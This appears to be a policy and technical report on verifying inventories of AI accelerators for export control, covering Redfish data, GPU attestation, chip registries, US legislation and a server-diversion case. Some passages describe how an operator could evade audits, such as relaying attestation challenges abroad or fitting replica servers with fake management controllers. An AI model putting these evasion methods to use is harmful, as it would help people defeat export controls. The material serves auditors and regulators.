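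NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that its verification software can report, including the GPU model, the driver and firmware versions, and whether debugging is on. The list doesn't include a serial number. Version 1.0 included the GPU's UUID, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 don't. All three versions have a field called "ueid", for Universal Entity Id. NVIDIA doesn't explain there how it derives this value, so a registry would have to ask whether it stays the same for the GPU's life and how to match it to a serial number.

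A draft standard with an NVIDIA co-author has the same gap. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for the results of checking a server's CPU and GPUs together. For each GPU, the format provides the public attestation key, the maker and the model, but no serial number. The sample also has a "ueid", but its value is the bytes 1 to 15 in order, an obvious placeholder.

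The "serial number" field in a certificate holds a number that the issuer assigns to the certificate itself. A program shouldn't assume that it matches the serial number on the GPU's label.

Some of NVIDIA's other devices sign more specific data. On the GB200 switch tray, a small security chip signs measurements for each component. NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* states that each security chip returns 64 measurements, some of them device-specific, "such as a serial number". That number may belong to the security chip rather than to the component it protects. NVIDIA also leaves serial numbers out of its reference values and tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. This makes sense for checking firmware, which should be the same on every unit, but a registry that used an ordinary verifier would discard the serial number, the field it most needs.

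The ConnectX-8 network card signs data in a format based on PLDM. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, one of the card's signed measurements follows the layout of the reply to QueryDeviceIdentifiers, the PLDM query for the maker and model. Another includes 64 bits of a number that is unique to the chip. SPDM measurements can therefore contain ordinary data as well as hashes, and NVIDIA could probably add a GPU's serial number to them. However, if the GPU read the serial number from a memory chip that the operator could rewrite, the operator could change the number and the GPU would sign the false one.

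AMD documents SPDM for the Alveo MA35D, a video-processing card. The card's first measurement is a nine-byte "unique ID", but *SPDM Attestation*, from Xilinx (part of AMD), explains that this is three firmware version numbers in a row. Two cards with the same firmware would therefore have the same "unique ID". AMD doesn't appear to have published an equivalent description for its Instinct GPUs, so whether they sign a serial number is unknown.

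To make attestation useful for counting, a maker could give the authority a table with each GPU's serial number and a hash of its device key. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for a million GPUs would take up 32 megabytes. The table should use the key burned into the fuses, not the attestation key. On the H100, the attestation key depends on the firmware, so an update can change it, and a registry based on it could then count one GPU twice.

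A device key can also show that a repair replaced the GPU but kept the board's old serial number, because the new GPU signs with a different key.

### Supported GPUs and modes

NVIDIA developed GPU attestation for confidential computing, which lets a cloud customer process data on a GPU without the cloud company being able to read it. Before sending any data, the customer wants proof that the GPU is genuine and correctly configured. Gu and colleagues state that NVIDIA introduced this with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It also covers the next generation, Blackwell, and NVIDIA's *Compatibility* lists driver version 575 as the minimum for most Blackwell products. NVIDIA's list of claims is out of date on this point because it describes a check that accepts only Ampere or Hopper.

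Google Cloud has separate report types for different server configurations: a single GPU, several GPUs with secure access, and a mode called protected PCIe. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a multi-GPU system that encrypts the links between GPUs and the link to the CPU. The customer checks the GPU's report together with a signed statement from the CPU.

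This creates practical problems for an inventory. Confidential computing on an H100 requires both a CPU with similar protection and a protected virtual machine. The mode change takes effect only after the GPU resets, so an operator in the middle of a long computation would have to interrupt it. An operator that rents out whole servers may never use the mode.

The evidence also usually bypasses the BMC. Intel, whose Trust Authority service checks CPUs and GPUs together, says the GPU's evidence comes from the NVIDIA driver on the same server.

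It may become possible to get signed measurements from GPUs through the BMC. Kostal and colleagues write that a GPU can respond "out of band for infrastructure attestation", meaning outside the server's operating system. The Open Compute Project's draft also requires accelerators to support SPDM. However, the switch tray's list of five components contains no GPUs. Another NVIDIA manual, *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, lists switch chips, network cards and security chips that support SPDM over MCTP, but it covers only networking products. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a full example of a GPU returning signed measurements through Redfish.

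| Device | Documented attestation | Through the BMC |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper GPUs | Yes, in confidential-computing mode | No published example |
| NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | Yes, in confidential-computing mode | Planned or possible, but no published example |
| Components of NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray | Yes | Yes, through ComponentIntegrity |
| AMD Alveo MA35D | Yes, for firmware | Not established |
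| AMD Instinct GPUs | Not established | Not established |

### Signed factory lists

Some server makers sign a list of a server's parts before they ship it. The list contains serial numbers, but it describes the server only as it left the factory.

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry association for hardware security, defines a format called the platform certificate. The server maker uses it to list the server's components, with details such as maker, model and serial number, and signs the list. The certificate also refers to the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own key. This ties the list to one server, so an operator can't use it for another server without also moving the TPM.

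Dell and HPE offer their own versions:

- Dell's Secured Component Verification stores a signed certificate of the factory-installed components in the server. The buyer runs a Dell program that compares the certificate with the components it finds.
- HPE can ship servers with a platform certificate based on TCG's format, which the buyer checks in a similar way.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) demonstrated such checks in its practice guide SP 1800-34, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022). NIST worked with Dell, HPE, Intel and other companies to check laptops and servers on delivery and again during use. The guide shows how a buyer can use the certificates that makers already supply.

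TCG's certificate format can describe a GPU, but the server maker decides which components to list, so GPU coverage varies. An authority would need to see a sample certificate for each server model, because a maker could list eight GPUs, only the baseboard that carries them, or neither. On some Dell servers, the buyer would also have to run the comparison with the server on, because Dell's BMC doesn't list the H100 board when the server is off.

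After a repair, the list is out of date. If a technician replaces EX000105 with EX000977, the check will report a mismatch even though nobody did anything wrong. TCG's solution is a delta certificate, which records components added, removed or changed since the original certificate. The repair company has to issue it, and the authority has to decide which repair companies it trusts. Without a delta or a new certificate, the authority needs other evidence that the replacement was legitimate.

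The factory list is signed, but the program often reads the current serial numbers from unsigned data. If an operator sold one of the eight GPUs and made the BMC keep reporting its serial number, the comparison would still succeed.

Even so, a factory list is useful evidence. An operator can't claim that a server arrived with four GPUs if the maker signed a list of eight. The authority can also get the list directly from the maker, so the operator can't withhold it.

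### A genuine chip at another site

A signed reply proves that a genuine chip answered a recent challenge, but it doesn't show where the chip is. Suppose an operator sells a server with eight GPUs to a foreign buyer but keeps them in its declared inventory. When the authority sends eight nonces, the operator can set up a relay. It forwards the nonces to the buyer over the internet, the GPUs sign them abroad, and the buyer sends back eight valid signatures for the operator to pass to the authority.

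*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also notes that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't establish a machine's physical location. It proposes identifying a GPU by small differences in its memory timing and adding evidence of its network location. The method needs no key from the manufacturer, but an authority would want independent tests against a dishonest operator before relying on it.

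An authority could also time the reply to detect whether the request was relayed to another site. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so relaying a request to a site 1,000 kilometers away and back adds at least 10 milliseconds. Redfish is poorly suited to this test because the BMC on NVIDIA's switch tray collects measurements as a background task. If the duration of that task varies by a second, an extra 10 milliseconds would be too small to detect. A timing test would need a device that answers quickly and predictably.

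Linking the GPU to its server makes some relays harder. Kostal and colleagues' format can report whether the CPU and GPUs are "provably bound to each other", and it includes an identifier for the physical CPU platform. An operator that sold a single GPU and kept the server would have difficulty passing the check. But if it sold the whole server, the CPU and GPUs could all answer from the new site.

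The most direct remedy is to send an inspector, who can disconnect a server from outside networks and send the challenge to its BMC over a cable. The operator would then need a hidden connection to relay the challenge.

A relay also depends on the foreign buyer, who has to keep the GPUs connected and let the seller use them to answer challenges at any time. A buyer that wanted to stay hidden may not agree, and if it disconnected the GPUs, the next challenge would fail. Frequent, unannounced challenges are therefore worthwhile even if each one can be relayed.

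No signature can reveal an omitted chip, because the authority can't challenge a GPU that it doesn't know about.

### Leaked keys and known weaknesses

If an operator extracted a GPU's secret key, an ordinary computer could sign replies for that GPU. The operator could then sell the GPU and still pass the checks. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the chip from their analysis because they are difficult and have a high chance of destroying the chip. An operator trying to create a phantom chip would gain little from such an attack, because it would probably ruin the GPU the operator wants to sell.

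Each H100 has its own key, so a leak from one GPU doesn't let anyone imitate the others. If a key that NVIDIA uses to sign certificates leaked, the damage would be far worse, because the thief could create identities for GPUs that never existed. Makers can limit the damage by using several signing keys. For the TPM in the switch tray, NVIDIA has separate certificate authorities for its manufacturing facilities. If one of these signing keys leaked, NVIDIA could revoke the certificates that depend on it, but honest owners would then need new certificates or another way to prove what they have.

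An attacker might also find a software flaw that lets them use the signing key without extracting it. The H100's attestation key is linked to its firmware, so once NVIDIA fixes such a flaw, an authority can require the new firmware and reject reports from the old version.

Research on NVIDIA's confidential computing has found weaknesses, mainly in how it protects customers' data. Gu and colleagues studied six paths that data takes between the CPU and GPU. On one path, the GPU and driver encrypt the commands but leave most of the accompanying information readable. An attacker who controls the server could use that information to follow the GPU's activity and possibly reorder or repeat commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

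These findings don't show that anyone can forge an H100's signature, so they do little to directly weaken its use for counting. Their assumptions are still relevant to a dishonest operator, because the attacker in the analysis can control the operating system and the BMC, replace firmware and remove GPUs. Gu and colleagues also cite many recent attacks on the CPU protections that NVIDIA's system relies on. An authority can reduce its exposure to these attacks by collecting the GPU's original signed report and checking it off the operator's server. If it relied instead on a "pass" from a program on that server, a compromised CPU could falsify the result.

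### Dependence on the maker

An authority that verifies NVIDIA GPUs relies on NVIDIA for the device certificates, the revocation service and the reference values. To match keys to serial numbers, it would also need NVIDIA's production records. Using another company's verification service doesn't necessarily remove this dependence. Intel's Trust Authority, for example, checks the CPU's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service.

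Outsiders also have few ways to check the design. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, driver code and experiments, because NVIDIA has published few details and keeps most of the software closed. Their sources conflicted on which processor inside the GPU performs attestation.

Relying on an American company may be acceptable for American export controls, but other governments may not trust it under an international agreement. Another authority could add its own certificate to each device. NVIDIA allows customers to do this on BlueField-3, which has extra slots for certificate chains, but does not support outside certificates on the switch tray's security chips (NVIDIA, 2026). An added certificate would also help only from the day an inspector installed it, and the inspector would first have to be sure that the device was genuine.

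### The three kinds of evidence compared

The table assumes that the factory list includes GPUs and that the authority chooses the nonce and checks the signatures itself.

| Question | Unsigned Redfish data | Signed factory list | Live attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the operator change the record unnoticed? | Yes | No, unless it has the maker's key | No, unless it has the device's key |
| Is the chip genuine? | Not proven | The server maker states that it installed it | Yes, if no key has leaked |
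| What is its serial number? | The number the BMC reports | The number at shipment | For NVIDIA GPUs, only the maker can match the key to a number |
| Which firmware does it run? | The version label it reports | Not proven | Firmware that matches the maker's reference values |
| Is the chip working now? | Not proven | Not proven | Yes |
| Is it at the declared site? | Not proven | Not proven | Not proven, because of relays |
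| What happens after a repair? | The new number appears at the next honest collection | The list is wrong until someone issues a new or delta certificate | The new GPU answers with a different key |
| Are any chips missing from the inventory? | Not proven | It can reveal GPUs left out of a listed server, but not an undeclared server | Not proven |

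## Matching inventory records to a chip registry

To find chips that an operator left out of its inventory, an authority needs a list that the operator didn't write. A chip registry can supply one if it records each accelerator from the factory, where the manufacturer assigns its serial number, through later sales, moves and repairs. The authority can then use the operator's Redfish records to check that the GPUs registered at a site are still in its servers.

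### What a registry has to record

| Event | What the registry records | Best source | What Redfish adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Maker, serial number, part number, date | Manufacturer | Nothing |
| First sale | Buyer, date, delivery address | Manufacturer | Nothing |
| Transfer | Seller, buyer, date | Both parties | The number leaves one fleet and may appear in another |
| Change of location | New site, server, date | Operator | The server that now holds the GPU, but not the building |
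| Repair | Old and new serial numbers, repair company | Repair company and operator | The new number |
| Export | License or exemption, destination, end user | Exporter | Nothing |
| Destruction | Date, method, witness | Recycler and operator | The number stops appearing |

In Redfish data, a destroyed GPU looks the same as one that the operator sold or left in a powered-off server. Each disappearance from the data therefore needs a document to explain it. The record of the first sale might also not identify the data center, because the manufacturer's customer is often a server maker or distributor.

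### Proposals for a registry

Convergence Analysis expected an American registration policy to require manufacturers to register the chips they make and companies to report transfers. Registration by manufacturers looked fairly easy in 2024, because NVIDIA and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market and the government would need to deal with only two or three vendors.

Transfer reports are harder to require. The United States makes American companies report transfers of defense equipment, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring reports of sales between two foreign companies. The government would have to expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad, and threaten to cut off companies that didn't comply. Convergence Analysis did not expect the first version of such a policy to require security features on the chips,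 since these are hard to build and people could probably bypass them.

OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, is a proposed international non-profit that would keep a worldwide chip register. Manufacturers would send it each chip's identifier when the chip is made. Buyers would have to confirm every sale, because a seller could otherwise get rid of an entry by naming a buyer who never received the chip. The proposed deadline for reporting a transfer is seven days. The register would also cover rentals, to show who uses a chip as well as who owns it.

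Ideally, the identifiers in OHGOOD's register would be hard to remove or forge, and software could read them remotely, but the plan would start with ordinary serial numbers. To encourage compliance, it suggests a refundable deposit of, say, 5 percent of a chip's price, returned to the current owner in five yearly payments. The deposit would be $2,000 for a $40,000 chip, or $16 million for 8,000 of them. An owner whose entries failed a random check could lose part of the deposit.

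Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper on verifying rules for AI training describes a scheme in which firmware on each chip saves snapshots of its work, and the developer has to show that the snapshots come from a permitted training run. The scheme includes a directory of chip owners because a developer could evade these checks by training on chips that the inspectors don't know about. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also recommended a chip registry in a 2023 working paper on chip smuggling to China.

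None of these proposals appears to call for BMC or Redfish data. OHGOOD comes closest, because it describes software-readable identifiers as desirable. The idea that Redfish records could keep a registry up to date is therefore inferred from what the records contain, and no government appears to have tried it.

### The account and the matching rule

A registry can treat each site like a warehouse and keep an account of its stock:

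closing stock = opening stock + receipts − transfers − retirements

In a site's account, receipts are GPUs that arrive, including replacements. Transfers are GPUs that leave for a buyer, another site or a repair center. Retirements are destroyed GPUs. An owner's account would differ, because a GPU at a repair center has left the site but may still belong to the operator. If the center repairs the GPU and returns it, the site records a receipt under the old serial number, and nobody registers a new chip.

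A phantom chip and an omitted chip cancel out in the total, so the registry also has to match serial numbers one by one. A reasonable rule is to match a reported GPU to a registered one if they have the same maker and serial number and the part number fits the registered model.

The matching program may standardize the maker's name and remove stray spaces, but it should not drop leading zeros or accept a serial number that differs in one digit. A person should review these near matches. If two servers report the same serial number in the same collection, the program should count it once and flag it, because one of the records may be a copy.

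### An example with 8,000 GPUs

A register lists 8,000 GPUs in 1,000 servers with eight positions each. The operator collects its Redfish data and gets 7,972 different serial numbers, of which 7,960 are in the register. The other 12 belong to replacement GPUs that nobody has registered yet. The remaining 40 registered GPUs are missing from the data. Of these, 24 are in three servers that are off, 12 were returned for repair, and nobody can account for the other four.

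| Group | GPUs | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Registered and seen | 7,960 | The match itself, if the authority accepts the operator's data |
| Seen but not registered | 12 | Repair orders that pair each new number with an old one, and the maker's shipping record for the new GPU |
| In three servers that are off | 24 | A new collection after the operator switches the servers on |
| Returned for repair | 12 | A receipt from the maker or repair company that lists the serial numbers |
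| Unexplained | 4 | A bill of sale, destruction certificate or theft report, if one exists |

Matching the inventory records to the registry shows that 40 GPUs are missing and 12 others have arrived, whereas comparing only the totals would show a net loss of 28 (8,000 − 7,972).

The 997 servers that are on have 7,976 positions, and 7,972 of these returned a serial number. The four that returned none may account for the four unexplained GPUs. If the operator has kept its last snapshot, it can look up which servers and positions held the missing GPUs and send a technician, who may find an empty socket or a GPU whose serial number the BMC failed to read.

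A maintenance ticket can explain why the servers are off, but it doesn't show that the 24 GPUs are still inside. If a server will be off for months, someone has to open it and read the labels.

The account records the repairs as 12 receipts and 12 transfers, so the closing stock should be 8,000. The operator has seen 7,972 GPUs and can provisionally add the 24 in the three servers, which makes 7,996. The account is four GPUs short, or 0.05 percent of the register.

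A difference that small may be a clerical error, but an operator that lost four GPUs every month would lose 48 in a year, enough to fill six servers. The registry should therefore keep unexplained GPUs on the account until a document shows what happened to them, instead of writing them off at the end of each month.

### The manufacturer's ledger

If an operator registered 8,000 invented serial numbers and programmed its BMCs to report them, every reported number would match the registry. The manufacturer's ledger, which records each chip's serial number and the customer that received it, gives the registry a list that the operator can't edit.

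With the ledger, a registry can reject a serial number that the manufacturer never issued, and question one that the manufacturer sold to somebody else. It can also look for omitted chips. If the ledger shows deliveries of 8,200 GPUs to this operator and the register lists 8,000, the operator has to account for the other 200, which it may have sold or kept as spares in a storeroom. The Redfish records alone could not have revealed this discrepancy.

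The ledger becomes less useful when a chip is resold, because the second buyer may have no contact with the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware reported that C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and traced $13.4 million worth of NVIDIA GPUs through regional trade routes. Some of the purchases went through shell companies or research initiatives. The ledger's record of the first buyer is then correct, but the GPU may already be in another country.

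A manufacturer's own checks can extend the ledger beyond the first sale. C4ADS linked Megaspeed, a Singapore company, to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, and American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said NVIDIA had studied Megaspeed's deployments of its GPUs and "counted every one". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department nevertheless put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, on November 23, 2026. Although a manufacturer is independent of its customer's database, it earns money from that customer. NVIDIA's count may be right, but outsiders would need the serial numbers and dates to check it.

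Export licenses can't replace the ledger, because an approval doesn't show that chips were delivered. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records of approvals for nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers as of May 11, 2026. None of those chips had shipped by then, so a registry that entered approvals as receipts would have listed nearly 880,000 chips that the buyers had not received.

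Chips sold before the registry began are another gap. The manufacturer may still know the first buyer of a GPU from 2022, but the registry has to ask the current owner to come forward. Its initial count of old chips would therefore rely partly on owners' declarations, and the ledger could be used to check whether each serial number exists and who first bought the chip. The uncertainty should shrink as operators retire old GPUs.

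Manufacturers outside the authority's jurisdiction may not supply a ledger. A US requirement for NVIDIA and AMD to supply ledgers would not automatically apply to a Chinese chipmaker such as Huawei. A data center's NVIDIA GPUs could all match the registry while a second hall is full of Chinese accelerators that the registry doesn't cover.

### Confidentiality and cost

A full list of serial numbers, sites and servers is sensitive. A competitor could use it to work out how much computing power a company has and how quickly it is growing, and a thief or a hostile state could use it to choose a target. OHGOOD nevertheless favors a public register, arguing that outsiders could help find hidden chips and would have more reason to trust the register. Many operators would probably resist making this information public. A confidential registry could still let the buyer of a used GPU look up only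 that GPU's serial number.

Operators could instead send a monthly summary with the opening stock, receipts, transfers, retirements, closing stock and unexplained items for each model and site. This would reveal less and take little work to read. But a summary has no serial numbers, so the authority couldn't compare it with the manufacturer's ledger or notice that two companies had counted the same GPU.

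Another option is to replace each serial number with its hash. For 8,000 GPUs, a list of 32-byte hashes takes up 256 kilobytes. If everyone calculates the hashes in the same way, the registry can match them without receiving the serial numbers. But serial numbers are easy to guess. The NVIDIA serial numbers in the company's documentation and OpenBMC's log have 13 digits, which allows 10¹³ combinations. A computer that tries 10 billion hashes per second could test them all in about 17 minutes and recover the serial numbers behind the hashes.

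A keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. But if each operator had its own key, the same GPU would have a different hash at each operator, and the registry couldn't match them. The registry could instead receive the plain numbers, hash them with its own key, and store only the result. That would protect operators if someone stole the database, but they would still have to trust the registry with the plain numbers.

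A monthly summary is probably enough from an operator that the authority trusts, as long as the full list is available on request. The authority needs serial numbers from an operator it doesn't trust, because a summary can't show that a chip was swapped.

Collecting the data takes little effort, but people have to investigate the differences. The example leaves 19 cases to investigate: 12 repairs, three servers that are off and four unexplained GPUs. At the same rate, a registry of one million GPUs would produce 2,375 cases per collection, or 28,500 a year with monthly collection.

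The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would add work for ten full-time employees at BIS, the export-control agency, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Even if all ten each spent 1,500 hours a year only on reconciling records, they would have about half an hour per case, and they would also have to write regulations and process licenses. Operators would therefore have to resolve the cases caused by repairs and switched-off servers themselves and report only the unexplained GPUs. That would leave BIS with about 500 cases per collection for a million GPUs.

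### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was part of the defense package that Congress had yet to pass. The House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland says the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

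A July 2025 draft of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) shows how inventory records might be used. It covers AI chips under the export classifications 3A090 and 4A090 and some related products. The draft accepts periodic on-site audits or inventories as a security mechanism. It also lets a company headquartered in the United States certify that all its chips "are accounted for", if it keeps them under continuous and secure control. The other options are software that estimates a chip's location by timing its exchange of messages with a trusted server, and other methods that the Commerce Department approves for verifying location with "significant confidence".

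Redfish records could support the inventory or the certification, since a company has to count its chips before it certifies them. They would not qualify as location verification on their own because they contain no reliable evidence of where a building is. The draft neither directs Commerce to mandate location hardware on the chip nor forbids it from doing so.

License holders would have to promptly report any credible information they obtained that a chip was at the wrong location, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. An unexplained difference between the register and the Redfish data could be the first piece of such information, though four missing numbers alone may not be credible evidence of diversion.

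The draft also contains a clause that would let Commerce keep a record of chips with their locations and current end users, and require license holders to supply the data. This comes close to a chip registry, but the draft does not mention serial numbers. Deleted and added words run together in the marked-up text, so this clause may be one of the deletions. The committee approved its own version eight months later, and details may have changed again in the defense package.

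Companies that don't need a license could have duties too. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to require those involved in making, selling or transferring advanced AI chips to give the department information on request. It thinks they would have this information readily available.

### Export rules already in force

In November 2026, BIS tightened its licensing rules with an interim final rule, in force since November 19, that requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports under a new section, 743.10. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) instead describes the monthly reports as the recipients'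 duty. Who reports matters for a registry because the exporter knows which chips it shipped and the recipient knows which ones it has now.

None of the law firms that have summarized the rule mentions serial numbers, so it is unclear whether the monthly reports must include them. A report with only quantities and models would help an authority track the total, but not match individual GPUs.

The rule also covers remote access. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), this limit equals about 750 H100 GPUs. If the 8,000 GPUs in the example were H100s, the operator would reach the limit by renting about 9 percent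 of them to such companies.

An inventory can supply the number and model of the GPUs for the calculation, but it can't show who rents them. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the exporter must obtain and keep records of how the data center checks its customers. If the data center refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use.

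A hardware inventory can't detect every transfer as BIS defines the term. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that a change from a permitted to a prohibited use counts as a transfer within the country, even if the GPUs stay in the same building with the same operator. Their serial numbers also stay the same, so only a record of customers would reveal the change. Data centers that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to the restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, though the rule doesn't define that volume.

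NVIDIA plans to require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. This supplier requirement is, for now, the clearest duty that involves serial numbers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that don't comply.

### Objections in the United States and abroad

The semiconductor industry's complaint that tracking is untested applies mainly to location signals. Companies already count their GPUs, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill's information requests to cost less than $214 million a year, the federal threshold for a costly private-sector mandate. Reporting on customers is a bigger burden. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle data centers to the information they now need, and that operators will have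 to find a way to measure computing power across all their customers.

A company may also worry about what the government will do with a registry later. Convergence Analysis thinks registration would do little harm to innovation because it doesn't restrict anything, but also that a registry would make limits on a company's computing power easier to enforce. A company that opposes such limits therefore has a reason to oppose the registry.

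The main objection outside the United States is likely to be that the US government would be monitoring other countries' data centers. Convergence Analysis predicts substantial resistance from American allies if the United States enforces transfer reports worldwide. A foreign operator might have to report a sale to BIS even if the buyer is in the same country.

National registers could reduce this resistance. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries keep their own records of nuclear material and share data with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Malaysia may be moving toward a national record of GPUs. Its trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Investigators could compare a Malaysian import record with NVIDIA's sales to Malaysia if both identify GPUs in the same way.

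## Auditing a declared inventory

A registry can show that an operator's declaration agrees with the sales records, but someone has to visit the building to see whether the servers are there. In a case that US prosecutors made public in March 2026, inspectors visited a warehouse that, according to the indictment, the defendants had filled with fake servers.

### The Supermicro-linked case

Of the three defendants, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the server maker Supermicro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they arranged for "Company-1", in Southeast Asia, to order GPU servers as if for its own use, and a shipping firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes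 and sent them to China without an export license.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The Justice Department doesn't give a total value for the diverted servers, which may be less than $2.5 billion.

The defendants allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, to satisfy Supermicro's compliance staff. Supermicro carried out an audit in August 2025, and the Commerce Department carried out an inspection in December. Prosecutors say that before the December inspection, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

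According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment also alleges that Liaw and Chang took steps to lift holds that Supermicro's compliance team had placed on shipments. Chang also allegedly managed access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data-center space for its purchases.

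On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and he will be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. It is unclear from either report whether he admitted the hair dryer episode.

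Sun's plea doesn't establish that Liaw or Chang is guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2026) reports that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang had not appeared in court when Sun entered his plea. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

In another case, prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong with hiring workers to replace the NVIDIA labels on real chips with labels from an invented company, "SANDKYAN", according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. If both sets of allegations are true, smugglers have disguised real chips as well as putting genuine labels on fake servers, so an auditor can't rely on a label alone.

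### What a live query would have added

A non-working replica has no functioning BMC, so it can't answer a Redfish request. If the inspectors had picked ten servers on the spot and asked for their inventories, they would have received no replies and had good reason to open the cases.

However, these servers were supposedly in storage, and a genuine server in a box doesn't respond either. The operator would have to unpack each one and connect it to power and a network. The BMC might then respond without listing the GPUs, which some Dell models omit until the whole server is on. A warehouse may have enough electricity and cooling to test only a few servers at a time.

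An operator that expects the query could also put a small computer inside each replica and program it to imitate a BMC, with eight GPU entries and serial numbers copied from the delivery papers. The replies would then match the declaration, the transferred labels and the manufacturer's ledger, since every number would come from the same genuine sale.

The auditor would therefore have to check that the reply came from a real server. One way is to have the operator run a demanding computation on all eight GPUs while the auditor measures the server's power use. A small computer imitating a serial number wouldn't draw several kilowatts by itself, but a heater could make up the difference. Attestation is a better test because the small computer has no genuine GPU key, although a cooperative buyer in China could still answer the challenge through a relay.

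NVIDIA's reported response to the smuggling cases focused on buyers. *Exportstreit trifft NVIDIA* (finanzen.at, 2026) cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that NVIDIA had drawn up a list of approved customers in Asia and tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. More than half of the previous customers failed to qualify, though they can apply again after making changes. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that NVIDIA also sent field inspectors and called customers to find out whether their businesses were genuine. Such checks might expose a front company before it receives any servers, but they don't replace an audit of servers it already has.

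### An audit in six steps

An audit that combines Redfish records with physical checks could proceed as follows:

1. The operator files its declaration and can no longer change it. The file lists each GPU's maker, serial number, part number, server and position, and includes spares and GPUs away for repair. The auditor keeps a copy. If a GPU moves between the filing and the visit, the operator has to provide a dated document.
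2. The auditor chooses servers at random and names them only on arrival. With a week's notice, the operator could borrow real servers for just those positions. If the operator has several sites, the auditor should visit them on the same day or mark each server it has checked, so that nobody can present the same server twice.
3. The auditor makes the queries with its own laptop, connected by cable to each server's BMC. The operator provides a temporary password and makes sure that the server is on. This bypasses the operator's collection software and database, but the operator could still have altered the BMC.
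4. The auditor compares the electronic serial numbers with the declaration, the labels and the manufacturer's ledger, and saves the original replies.
5. Where the GPUs support attestation, the auditor disconnects the server from outside networks and sends a challenge with its own nonce. On an H100, the operator may have to interrupt its work for this.
6. The auditor has some of the servers opened, counts the GPU modules and looks for hardware that doesn't belong there, such as a second computer connected to the management port.

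Labels on the outside of a server are readable in step 4, but those on the GPUs may not be readable until step 6. The manufacturer should send its ledger directly to the auditor, because a copy from the operator could be false.

A mismatch can have an innocent cause:

| Finding | Possible honest cause | Possible deception | What the auditor should request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server doesn't reply | The BMC has crashed | The server is a replica | Another query after a restart, then an open case |
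| The BMC and the GPU's label give different numbers | A repair left old data in memory | Somebody moved the label or changed the data | The repair order and an attestation |
| The BMC and label agree, but the number isn't in the declaration | A technician installed a spare | The operator borrowed a GPU for the visit | The repair order and the GPU's delivery record |
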